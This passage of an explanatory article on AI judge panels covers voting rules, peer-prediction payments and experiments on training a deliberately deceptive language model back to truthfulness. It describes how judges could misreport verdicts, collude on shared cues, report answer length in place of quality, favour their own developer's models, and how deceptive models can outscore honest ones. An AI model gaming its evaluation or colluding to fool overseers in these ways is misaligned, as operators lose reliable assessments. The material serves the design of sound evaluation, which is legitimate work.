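C needs to predict roughly how the others will vote. If A and B had ranked the answers Z, Y, X, W, the same misreport would have turned a tie between Y and Z into a win for Z, which C's true ranking places below Y. Hiding the other judges' rankings makes manipulation riskier, although a judge may still predict them. Picking a judge at random and using its first choice is strategyproof, but the panel is then only as accurate as a randomly selected judge.

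Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a similar result in 2007 for criteria that are logically linked. In the earlier example of an answer that cites a study, the answer passes when the judges vote on each criterion, even though judges B and C would each fail it. If B's only goal is to get its own final verdict adopted, it can join C in reporting that the study doesn't exist, although B found that it does. A majority then rejects that criterion and the answer fails.

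Dietrich and List showed that voting on the criteria is strategyproof for judges who care about getting each criterion right, but not for judges who care only about the final verdict. Voting directly on the final verdict is strategyproof for both kinds of judges, because it is a majority vote between two options.

Their theorem shows that when the statements are linked closely enough, any rule that always gives complete and consistent verdicts, and under which each statement can be accepted or rejected, can be manipulated unless it follows one judge. This applies to a guide that asks whether two drugs interact, whether the answer warns of an interaction, and whether the warning is present exactly when it should be. The statements in the two-criterion example are linked more loosely, so the panel can avoid manipulation without following one judge, by accepting each criterion, and passing the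 answer, only when every judge does. But if five independent judges are each right 80% of the time on each criterion, a good answer passes only 11% of the time under this rule.

### When every judge wants the right verdict

Majority voting is strategyproof for a judge with a fixed preference for accepting or rejecting. A judge whose only goal is for the panel to be right may have reason to vote against its own conclusion, like the juror described earlier. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that honest voting is often not an equilibrium for such judges.

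Suppose five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, 90% of answers are acceptable, and a majority decides. One judge, C, concludes that an answer is unacceptable. C's vote matters only if the others split 2–2, in which case their verdicts cancel out. The odds that the answer is acceptable start at 9 to 1, and C's own conclusion divides them by 4, leaving 2.25 to 1. If the others vote honestly, C should therefore vote to accept the answer, despite its own conclusion.

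The operator can solve this by lowering the threshold to two acceptances out of five. C's vote then matters only when exactly one of the others accepts, in which case the odds that the answer is acceptable are 0.56 to 1 before counting C's own conclusion. The odds rise to 2.25 to 1 if C concludes that the answer is acceptable and fall to 0.14 to 1 if it concludes the opposite, so C should vote honestly in both cases. More generally, honest voting is an equilibrium when the threshold is the one that makes the best use of honest votes.

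Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that juries that must be unanimous to convict may convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority. Similarly, a panel that accepts an answer only if all five judges do may accept more bad answers than one that decides by majority, the opposite of what the operator intended. Suppose the judges are still right 80% of the time, half of the answers are acceptable, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

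If the others vote honestly, C's vote matters only when all four accept. Even if C concludes that the answer is unacceptable, the odds that it is acceptable are then 4⁴/4 = 64 to 1, so C should accept. But if every judge always accepted, the votes would contain no information. In the equilibrium where all the judges use the same strategy, a judge that concludes "unacceptable" still votes to accept about 55.5% of the time. The chance that a judge accepts is

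- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.555 = 0.911 for an acceptable answer;
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.555 = 0.644 for an unacceptable answer.

Each acceptance now multiplies the odds by only 0.911/0.644 = 1.414. Four acceptances multiply them by 4, which exactly cancels C's own conclusion, so C has no reason to prefer either vote.

| Rule and behaviour | Unacceptable answers accepted | Acceptable answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
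|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest votes | 5.8% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.03% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 11.1% | 37.2% | 75.8% |

When judges vote strategically, a unanimity rule accepts almost twice as many unacceptable answers as a majority vote. Adding judges raises the share of unacceptable answers accepted under unanimity towards 16%.

Andrew McLennan replied in 1998 that strategic voting need not harm a group whose members share a goal. The combination of strategies that best serves the goal must be an equilibrium, since otherwise one member could improve the group's result by changing how it votes. Consistent with this, the table shows that strategic judges are more accurate overall than honest ones under unanimity. The main problem is the unanimity rule, which wastes most of the panel's information. McLennan's argument does not show that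 the judges will find the best equilibrium.

A judge can make such calculations only if it knows the voting rule and has some idea of how accurate the other judges are. An operator can leave both out of the prompt and ask each judge for its own conclusion. If the threshold is also set correctly, a judge that works out the rule will still have no reason to misreport.

### The cost of strategyproofness

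Voting rules that remove any gain from misreporting can produce much worse results when participants want different things. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could manipulate a common training method in which labellers compare a model's outputs and the model learns from their choices. Each labeller wants the trained model to suit their own tastes.

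In one of their examples, two labellers compare two responses. The first labeller cares only about completeness and the second only about brevity. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on completeness and 0 on brevity. If the labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike brevity as much as it likes completeness. This cancels the second labeller's preference, so B wins. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

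Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller makes the result of an existing method almost worthless. But they also proved that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof method must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options. Both can leave almost everyone dissatisfied.

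They propose a compromise that works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each labeller values each feature of a response, such as completeness or brevity.
2. Take the median of the labellers' values for each feature.
3. Allow for errors in these estimates, and choose the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

Under certain assumptions, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as each labeller makes more comparisons. The result also approaches the best possible one as there are more labellers and comparisons. However, the method assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, which is often false in practice because a more complete answer is usually longer.

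The worst case of 1/k doesn't apply to judges who are all trying to estimate the same correct score. For them, the median is somewhat less precise than the mean. If five judges have independent, normally distributed errors, their median is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 such judges. That loss of precision is reasonable when judges may gain by exaggerating. If the judges have no stake in the score and faulty scores are rare, the operator can use the mean.

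## Rewarding honest verdicts without an answer key

Voting rules can remove the gain from misreporting, but they don't reward careful reading. Peer prediction is designed to reward both care and honesty without gold items, by comparing a judge's reports with those of other judges.

### Why paying for agreement fails

A judge that earns a point for matching another judge may do best by hiding its conclusion, as C did in the warfarin example. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, contains an example of the same problem. The example is about product ratings, but its numbers work equally well for lenient judges. Suppose half of the answers are acceptable, and each judge concludes "acceptable" for 85% of the acceptable answers and 45% of the unacceptable ones, independently of the others.

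Suppose judge C concludes that an answer is unacceptable. The chance that it really is unacceptable is now 78.6%. But these judges miss so many bad answers that another judge will still conclude "acceptable" with probability

0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 = 0.54.

C therefore earns the point 54% of the time if it reports "acceptable" and 46% of the time if it reports honestly. Judges that all accept everything without reading score even higher, because they always match, whereas honest judges match on only 62.5% of items.

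### Proper scoring rules

The fix uses a tool from forecasting called a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster should exaggerate. The Brier score squares the distance instead:

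- Forecasting 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- Forecasting 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25
- Forecasting 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

Honesty now gives the lowest expected penalty. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is never positive, and scores closer to zero are better.

### Scoring a verdict as a forecast of another verdict

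A scoring rule needs an outcome, and a panel without gold items doesn't have one. Miller and colleagues use another judge's report as the outcome:

1. From the judges' known error rates, the operator calculates how likely another judge is to report "acceptable" after each report that C could make. In the example, this is 71% if C reports "acceptable" and 54% if C reports "unacceptable".
2. C reports only its verdict.
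3. The operator treats the matching probability as C's forecast and scores it against the other judge's report.

If C concludes "unacceptable" and the other judge is honest, C's expected logarithmic scores are

- honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69;
- misreport: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

C should report its verdict honestly even though it expects to be in the minority, because reporting "acceptable" would commit it to a forecast of 71% when its actual forecast is 54%.

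The incentive to read the answer is weak, though. A judge that always reports "acceptable" without reading has an expected score of −0.656 against an honest judge, while a judge that reads and reports honestly averages −0.632. The operator can strengthen the incentive by multiplying all the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect honesty. In this example, reading is worthwhile only if the constant is more than 41 times the effort of reading, measured in the same units as the scores.

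The method also assumes that the operator knows the share of acceptable answers and the judges' error rates, and that the judges hold the same beliefs. A larger problem is that the judges can still score higher by all reporting "acceptable" than they would by reporting honestly. Each then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 every time, and no judge gains by changing only its own report. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) points out this weakness of the original method. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that the weakness is unavoidable when a method uses only two judges' verdicts on a single yes-or-no item. Every such method with a truthful equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium in which the judges score higher.

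An operator should therefore ask whether a mechanism makes honesty merely an equilibrium, the equilibrium with the highest reward, or a dominant strategy. If the truthful equilibrium has the highest reward, the judges can't gain by moving together to another one. Even if honesty is a dominant strategy, a mechanism can still give the judges higher rewards when they all misreport.

### Asking for predictions as well

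Dražen Prelec, who later helped to devise the surprisingly popular rule, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. The operator doesn't need to know any error rates. Instead, each judge reports a verdict and predicts what share of the judges will report each verdict. A judge that reports verdict k scores

ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the share of judges who report verdict j, yⱼ is this judge's prediction of that share, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for verdict k. The sum runs over all possible verdicts, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards verdicts that are more common than the judges predicted. The second part is a proper scoring rule for the predictions.

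In the earlier warfarin example, D and E reject the answer and predict that 35% of judges will do so. A, B and C accept it and predict that 10% will reject it. The geometric mean of the predictions for "unacceptable" is 16.5%, but 40% of the panel gives that verdict, so D and E score ln(0.40/0.165) = 0.89 for their verdict. The geometric mean for "acceptable" is 79%, but only 60% gives that verdict, so A, B and C score ln(0.60/0.79) = −0.28. With α set to 1, the prediction term lowers the scores of A, B and C by another 0.31 and those of D and E by only 0.01.

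A judge benefits from honesty because its own conclusion is evidence about what the others will conclude. A judge that finds an answer unacceptable will usually predict more rejections than the average judge does, so it predicts that "unacceptable" will be surprisingly common.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives higher expected scores for the verdicts. But the proof assumes an unlimited number of judges who share the same background beliefs. On a panel of five, one judge's report changes a verdict's share by 20 percentage points, so a judge can noticeably influence the result it is scored on. Later versions work with small panels but still require predictions.

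### Using many items instead

A panel usually judges many similar items, which lets the operator see how often two judges would match by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this to reward effort as well as honesty. They were writing about crowds of people who label images or grade one another's coursework, where a worker's accuracy depends on how hard they choose to work. For yes-or-no verdicts, their payment works like this:

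1. Give two judges several items in random order, without revealing how each item will count.
2. Pick a bonus item that both assessed, and add a point if their reports match.
3. Pick a different item for each judge, and subtract a point if those two reports match.

With the lenient judges, honest reports match on the same item 62.5% of the time and on different items 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, so each judge earns 0.08 points on average. If they all always report "acceptable", they gain a point and lose a point every time, so they score zero. A judge that does this while the others report honestly also averages zero.

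Honesty earns the highest reward here, tied only with both judges reversing every report. This guarantee requires the judges' conclusions to be positively correlated, meaning they match more often on the same item than on different items. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because if D reverses its reports, C's reward is 0.08 if it also reverses and −0.08 if it is honest.

The mechanism can fail with more than two possible verdicts. Suppose judges rate answers poor, fair or good. For each pair of ratings, take how often the two judges reach them on the same item and subtract how often they would by chance:

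| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Fair | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Good | −0.09 | −0.06 | +0.15 |

Honest judges earn 0.24, the sum of the diagonal. If both report "poor" whenever they conclude "fair", they also earn the two entries where one judge concludes "poor" and the other "fair", for a total of 0.30.

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) used 325,523 peer grades from online courses, covering 104 questions, to check how common this problem is. The condition under which honesty earns the highest reward held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

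Correlated Agreement solves this by counting two ratings as matching if their entry in the table is positive. Honest judges then score the sum of the positive entries, 0.30 in the example, and no behaviour can score higher. Judges that ignore the items still score zero. But judges that merge "poor" with "fair" also score 0.30, so they have no reason to distinguish the two. Ties like this arise when two ratings have the same pattern of signs in the table. About half of the 104 questions had no such ratings.

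The operator must know which entries are positive. With enough items, it can estimate the signs from the reports by splitting the items in half and scoring each half with the signs estimated from the other. Honest reporting then only approximately maximises a judge's reward. Schoenebeck and Yu extend the idea to continuous scores. They train a function to distinguish pairs of reports about the same item from pairs about different items, and reward judges more when the function can tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

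### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that makes honesty both dominant and best-paid, without any knowledge of error rates or correlations. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Two judges assess the same items without communicating, each in its own random order.
2. The operator splits the items into two batches and counts each combination of reports in each batch.
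3. For each batch, it calculates the determinant: the number of items both accept times the number both reject, minus the product of the two kinds of disagreement.
4. It multiplies the two determinants to get the payment.

Suppose C and D assess 16 items, split into two batches of eight:

| | D accepts | D rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1: C accepts | 3 | 1 |
| Batch 1: C rejects | 1 | 3 |
| Batch 2: C accepts | 4 | 1 |
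| Batch 2: C rejects | 0 | 3 |

The determinants are 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8 and 4 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 12, so each judge earns 96. If C had accepted everything, both of its "rejects" rows would contain only zeros, so both determinants and the payment would be zero. If C had reversed every report, the rows would have changed places, giving determinants of −8 and −12, whose product is still 96.

The mechanism works because misreporting shrinks the expected determinant. If C misreports a fraction x of its "acceptable" conclusions and a fraction y of its "unacceptable" ones, its expected payment is multiplied by

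(1 − x − y)².

If C misreports 10% of its "acceptable" conclusions and 10% of its "unacceptable" ones, its expected payment falls to 64% of what it would get by reporting honestly. If it instead reports half of its "unacceptable" conclusions as "acceptable", the payment falls to 25%. This factor is never more than 1 and doesn't depend on what D does, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But if D reports at random, C's expected payment is zero whatever C does.

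A judge that reverses every verdict earns the same reward as one that reports honestly, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. Testing judges on a few gold items, whose correct verdicts are known, could show which judges are reversing theirs.

More options mean larger tables, and the mechanism needs at least twice as many items as there are options, so yes-or-no verdicts need at least four. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) studied payments whose expected value never rises when a judge distorts its reports and is zero when the two judges' reports are unrelated. They proved that no useful payment of this kind exists with three items or fewer, and that with four or five the determinant payment is the only one, apart from rescaling. With six or more, others are possible.

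A payment based on so few items is noisy, and it depends on how the operator splits the items into two batches. A different split of the same 16 pairs of reports could give one batch with four joint acceptances and four joint rejections, and another with three joint acceptances, two joint rejections and three disagreements. The determinants would then be 16 and 4, and the payment would be 64 instead of 96. Aznag and colleagues give a version that doesn't depend on the order of the items and has the lowest possible variance for a given number of items.

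*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) describes a wider family of such payments and shows that paying by the determinant is not always the cheapest way to encourage effort.

The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | What the operator needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for agreement | Verdicts on one item | Truthful equilibrium only if judges always expect others to share their conclusion |
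| Miller and colleagues | Verdicts on one item, and the judges' error rates | Truthful equilibrium, but others may pay more |
| Bayesian truth serum | Verdicts and predictions from a very large panel | Truthful equilibrium with the best scores for verdicts |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes-or-no verdicts on at least three items | Honesty is best-paid, tied with joint reversal |
| Correlated Agreement | Verdicts on at least three items, and which ratings go together | Nothing pays more than honesty, but some misreports may tie |
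| Determinant | Verdicts on at least four items for yes-or-no questions | Honesty is dominant and best-paid, tied with reversal |

### Does a judge treat every item alike?

Kong's proof assumes that each judge uses the same strategy on every item, such as always being honest or always hiding a tenth of its rejections. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether a judge could gain by looking at all its conclusions together before choosing its reports.

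With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge can't gain by changing its strategy from item to item, provided the other judge sticks to one strategy. The expected determinant for a batch depends only on pairs of items about which the judge reached opposite conclusions, and honest reports give the largest total for those pairs. An operator can also make the assumption of a single strategy more plausible by sending a language model each item in a separate call with the same prompt, so that it never sees the batch.

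A judge may also hold a finer opinion than it can report. Suppose 10% of answers are unacceptable and judge C thinks a particular answer has a 30% chance of being unacceptable. C would naturally report "acceptable". But 30% is above the average, so another judge is more likely than usual to reject the answer, and C earns more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment by reporting "unacceptable". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that, for such judges and under some constraints on their strategies, the four-item determinant mechanism leads to the same cut-offs as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. An operator using these rewards may therefore receive "unacceptable" verdicts that mean "worse than usual" rather than "probably unacceptable".

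### When both judges report length

The guarantees cover judges that either report their conclusion about quality or distort it, but not judges that report something else about the answer. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by length.

Suppose half of the answers are acceptable and two judges independently assess quality correctly 80% of the time. Their verdicts match 68% of the time on the same item (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time on different items, so their average reward under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is 0.18 points. If instead half of the answers are longer than 200 words and both judges report "acceptable" for exactly those, their verdicts always match on the same item and match half the time on different items, so their average reward rises to 0.50. The determinant mechanism makes the difference larger. With two batches of eight items, the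 expected reward is about 25 for reporting quality and 196 for reporting length.

Whether both judges report quality or both report length, neither gains by switching alone, so both situations are equilibria. Reporting length earns a higher reward, even if length has nothing to do with quality. More accurate judges don't solve the problem, since two independent judges would have to be right every time to earn 0.50 by reporting quality. Judges who both report a feature found in only one answer in ten would still earn 0.18, the same as for reporting quality with 80% accuracy.

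This can happen without the judges communicating. Language models with similar training may respond to the same superficial features, and rewarding them for matching verdicts could strengthen this tendency. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

If the operator knows which feature the judges are reporting, it can remove their gain by comparing only answers that share that feature. For example, when all the answers are long, judges that report length rate every answer "acceptable" and earn nothing. This works only for features the operator has thought of, so checking some reports against gold items is a more general defence.

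### Mixing different kinds of items

The mechanisms also assume that the items look alike before the judges read them. Suppose half of a batch concerns vaccines, where 90% of answers are acceptable, and the other half concerns drug doses, where only 10% are. Judges can accept every vaccine answer and reject every dose answer without reading any of them. Judges who do this earn 0.50, while honest judges with 80% accuracy still earn 0.18.

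Scoring each topic separately makes this shortcut unprofitable. It also reduces the honest judges' payment to about 0.06, because judges match by chance much more often when most answers within a topic deserve the same verdict. The operator then needs more items to tell a careful judge from a careless one.

### Conditional independence and the best judge

Honesty is dominant under the determinant mechanism even without conditional independence. Conditional independence matters if the operator wants to use the payments to find out which judges are accurate. Kong proved that, with at least three informative, conditionally independent judges, differences in expected payment are proportional to differences in quality. A judge's quality is measured by the same determinant, computed between its reports and the true answers.

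Suppose judges A, B and C have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, and half of the answers are acceptable. If all three are independent, A earns 1.6 times as much as B or C. If B and C instead make many of the same mistakes and agree with each other on 90% of items, as in the earlier example, each earns about 3.6 times as much as A. All three still have reason to be honest, but an operator who used the payments as weights would give the best judge the least influence.

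### Collusion

A dominant strategy protects against a judge that acts alone, but not against two judges that plan their reports together. They could agree to accept an answer whenever the question begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If this rule accepts half of the items, they earn as much as the judges that measure length.

Shuffling the items separately for each judge stops judges from coordinating by position, such as by accepting every second item, but not by content. Copies of one model pose a similar risk without coordinating, because their reports may be nearly identical even when they are mostly noise. The operator should therefore score each judge against one that uses a different model.

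All these mechanisms also assume that a judge tries only to maximise its reward. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude cases such as a reviewer who wants to send more customers to a particular restaurant. A judge that strongly favours models from its own developer may give up some reward to help them.

### Rewards that are not proportional to the score

The guarantees so far concern a judge's average score, which is enough if the reward is proportional to the score. The reward is not proportional if the operator removes from the panel every judge that scores below a cut-off. A judge should then maximize its chance of staying above the cut-off, which may require a different strategy from maximizing its average score.

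Suppose two judges with 80% accuracy assess two items, half of all answers are acceptable, and the operator uses Correlated Agreement, with each item serving once as the bonus and once for the penalty. An honest judge scores 1 with a probability of 23%, −1 with a probability of 5%, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.18. A judge that always reports "acceptable" always scores 0. If the operator removes judges with negative scores, the honest judge has a 5% chance of being removed, while the judge that always reports "acceptable" has none.

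Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for mechanisms that prevent this. They require that, when the other judges are honest, an honest judge is at least as likely to reach any given score as a judge using any other strategy. A judge then has reason to be honest under any reward that rises with its score, including a bonus for passing a threshold. They know of no earlier mechanism that meets this condition without strong assumptions about the judges.

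One way to meet it is to turn the score into a lottery with a single prize. A judge with a score of s, between −1 and 1, wins with probability (s + 1)/2. The honest judge in the example wins 59% of the time and the lazy one 50%. Since a judge can only win or lose, every judge that prefers winning should be honest.

However, one lottery reveals little about how careful a judge was. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the items into separate groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. With 100 items in 50 pairs, the final score is about seven times as sensitive to effort, relative to its noise, as a single lottery on one pair.

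Their other solution, enforced agreement, modifies the payment for agreement that fails at the beginning of this section. The operator decides in advance how many acceptances and rejections to count from each judge. If a judge accepts too many answers, the operator changes randomly chosen acceptances to rejections until the totals match, then pays the judge for agreeing with the other judge. These changes would affect only the payment, so the panel can still use the original verdicts.

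Suppose the operator counts five acceptances and five rejections, and C, one of the 80% judges, concludes that seven of ten answers are acceptable. If C reports honestly, the operator changes two of its reports, and C expects 8 × 0.68 + 2 × 0.32 ≈ 6.1 matches. If C accepts all ten, the operator changes five at random, and C expects only 5. Reporting the more popular verdict no longer helps, because the operator reverses the extra reports of that verdict without knowing which reports were honest.

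For yes-or-no verdicts, this mechanism meets the condition whenever the judges' conclusions are positively correlated, regardless of the numbers the operator sets. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, using the error patterns in a real dataset about chemical compounds. In the simulation, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus produced a given level of effort for less money than the other mechanisms they compared.

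With three or more possible verdicts, enforced agreement no longer meets the condition, and honesty earns the best average score only if the operator knows or can estimate how the judges' conclusions are related. An operator that removes judges for low scores should therefore use enforced agreement for yes-or-no verdicts and grouped lotteries for ratings, although the lotteries need many more items than enforced agreement to show which judges are careful.

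## Tests of peer prediction on language models

The guarantees of peer prediction assume that judges maximise their rewards, which language models may not do. Most experiments so far have scored models that answer questions, and very few have scored models that judge other models' answers.

### How much one answer helps to predict another

Qiu and colleagues give models three roles. The source is the model whose answer receives a score. The target is another model that answered the same question. The expert is a language model, often a very small one, that predicts the target's answer. The source's score is

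log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert. The score is positive if the source's answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant takes every role except expert in turn, and its total score covers all targets and experts.

Slides by Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3. People who know the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but people who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4. Someone who can't solve the puzzle can therefore treat the ability to predict others' answers as a sign of knowledge.

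The expert reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question with only the source's answer. The software supplies the target's actual answer and records the probability the expert assigns to it, without having the expert write a prediction. It then repeats the measurement without the source's answers.

In one example, three participants answered a law question, and one invented an exception involving a "mind-reading specialist". Another participant's answer had a log-probability of −309.0 without this invention and −325.4 with it, a score of −16.4. The inventor's total was −16.7. An answer that named one exception totalled 34.9, and "all of the above", which is probably the correct option, totalled 33.8. These totals include a term for how well each answer predicts itself, which the proofs leave out. Without that term, the totals would be −21.4, 19.0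 and 9.5.

### Shared and varied beliefs

One of the paper's two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Each participant's payoff is their score, and each expert's payoff is calculated by applying a proper scoring rule to their probabilities. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

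The proof uses mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. When everyone is honest, the source's expected score equals the mutual information. Distorting an answer can't increase the mutual information, so the participants can't gain by all distorting their conclusions. They could still gain by reporting a shared cue unrelated to their conclusions.

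The other theorem lets priors vary, provided that everyone's prior comes from the same population. It requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I is the upper limit on how strongly two participants' answers can be associated, and L is the upper limit on how far two priors can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε on average by being the only dishonest one.

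If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the theorem requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts for a question with four options, and more than a million of each for free text of up to 1,024 characters. The experiments used 2 to 16 participants and usually one expert. Smaller groups may still work, because the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one, but it provides no evidence that they do.

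The slides also describe a problem that matters for the warfarin example. If judge C can determine that no other judge has found the drug interaction, C has no incentive to report it, because mentioning the interaction won't help an expert predict the other judges' answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no judge can determine that it alone has a piece of information. They call this a heuristic, not a robust solution.

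### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and removed the answer keys. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage:

1. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, one of them under an instruction to deceive.
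2. SmolLM-135M, an expert with 135 million parameters, supplied the probabilities for the scores.
3. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs.

The original model was right on 50.8% of questions. The table gives its accuracy after different amounts of deceptive training and after 6,400 steps of the repair:

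| Deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This recovered half to three fifths of the loss, though the paper describes it as most of the loss. The result is still striking for such a small expert. Training on a judge's scores out of ten worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the expert's size.

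The experiment is a weak test of the incentives, though. Three of the four participants answered honestly, so training on the high-scoring answers mostly meant copying honest versions of the same model. The researchers also collected all the answers before the repair began, so the model could not try new kinds of answers and discover one that scored well without being true.

### Does a weaker expert work better?

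Qiu and colleagues' most surprising claim is that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. They prompted some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then tested how well the scores identified the honest copies. The experts had 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it improved with more participants.

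Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it a lot. The pattern also appeared with participants from different model families and with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

Another of their experiments does not fit this pattern. They paired an honest and a deceptive copy of each of six models and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. The best result, 80.6%, came from a Qwen2.5 expert with 7 billion parameters and smaller participants with 1.5 billion. That expert also had the best average across the six participants, at 74%. A Qwen2.5 expert with 3 billion parameters averaged only 58%, and with 7-billion-parameter participants the honest copy scored higher just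 44% of the time. An operator should therefore test several experts on gold items, as Qiu and colleagues also recommend, rather than simply pick the smallest.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. This table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
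| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, higher-scoring answers were more often wrong. The largest ordinary judge has the highest correlation in the table, so an operator with a reasonably capable judge may do better by simply asking it. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That explains only part of it, because if half the answers are correct, normally distributed scores that separated right from wrong perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

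The scores are more informative when averaged over a whole subject. Across models and subjects, average score and accuracy correlated at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Larger versions of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, also tended to score higher.

### Dishonest majorities, cost and age

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. As a first test, they put one, two or three deceptive models in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive model scored below the honest ones, but two or three scored above them. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

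With the smaller expert, a deceptive model would have scored higher on average if it had switched to honest answers while the others kept theirs. This is encouraging because that comparison is the one that matters for a model acting alone. But the deceptive models shared only an instruction to mislead, and a group that planned a common lie could be harder to defeat.

With n participants and m experts, the method takes n² × m rounds of prediction per question, which is 256 for 16 participants and one expert. Each round takes little compute if the experts are small. The researchers used a cluster of 32 A100 graphics processors, and repeating the main experiments takes at least two. The expert must also report the probability of text that someone else wrote, which many commercial services don't allow, so the operator will usually have to run an open model.

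All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest one the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. The experiments do not show how well a small expert would handle the much longer and more sophisticated answers of current models.

### Paying judges for their verdicts

The experiment closest to a panel of judges comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three others, called discriminators, judge the answers:

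1. The generator answers a batch of eight questions.
2. Each discriminator separately reports whether each answer is correct.
3. Each discriminator earns the determinant payment, added up over the other two.
4. The software makes verdicts that would raise a discriminator's payment more probable. It repeats this for ten rounds.
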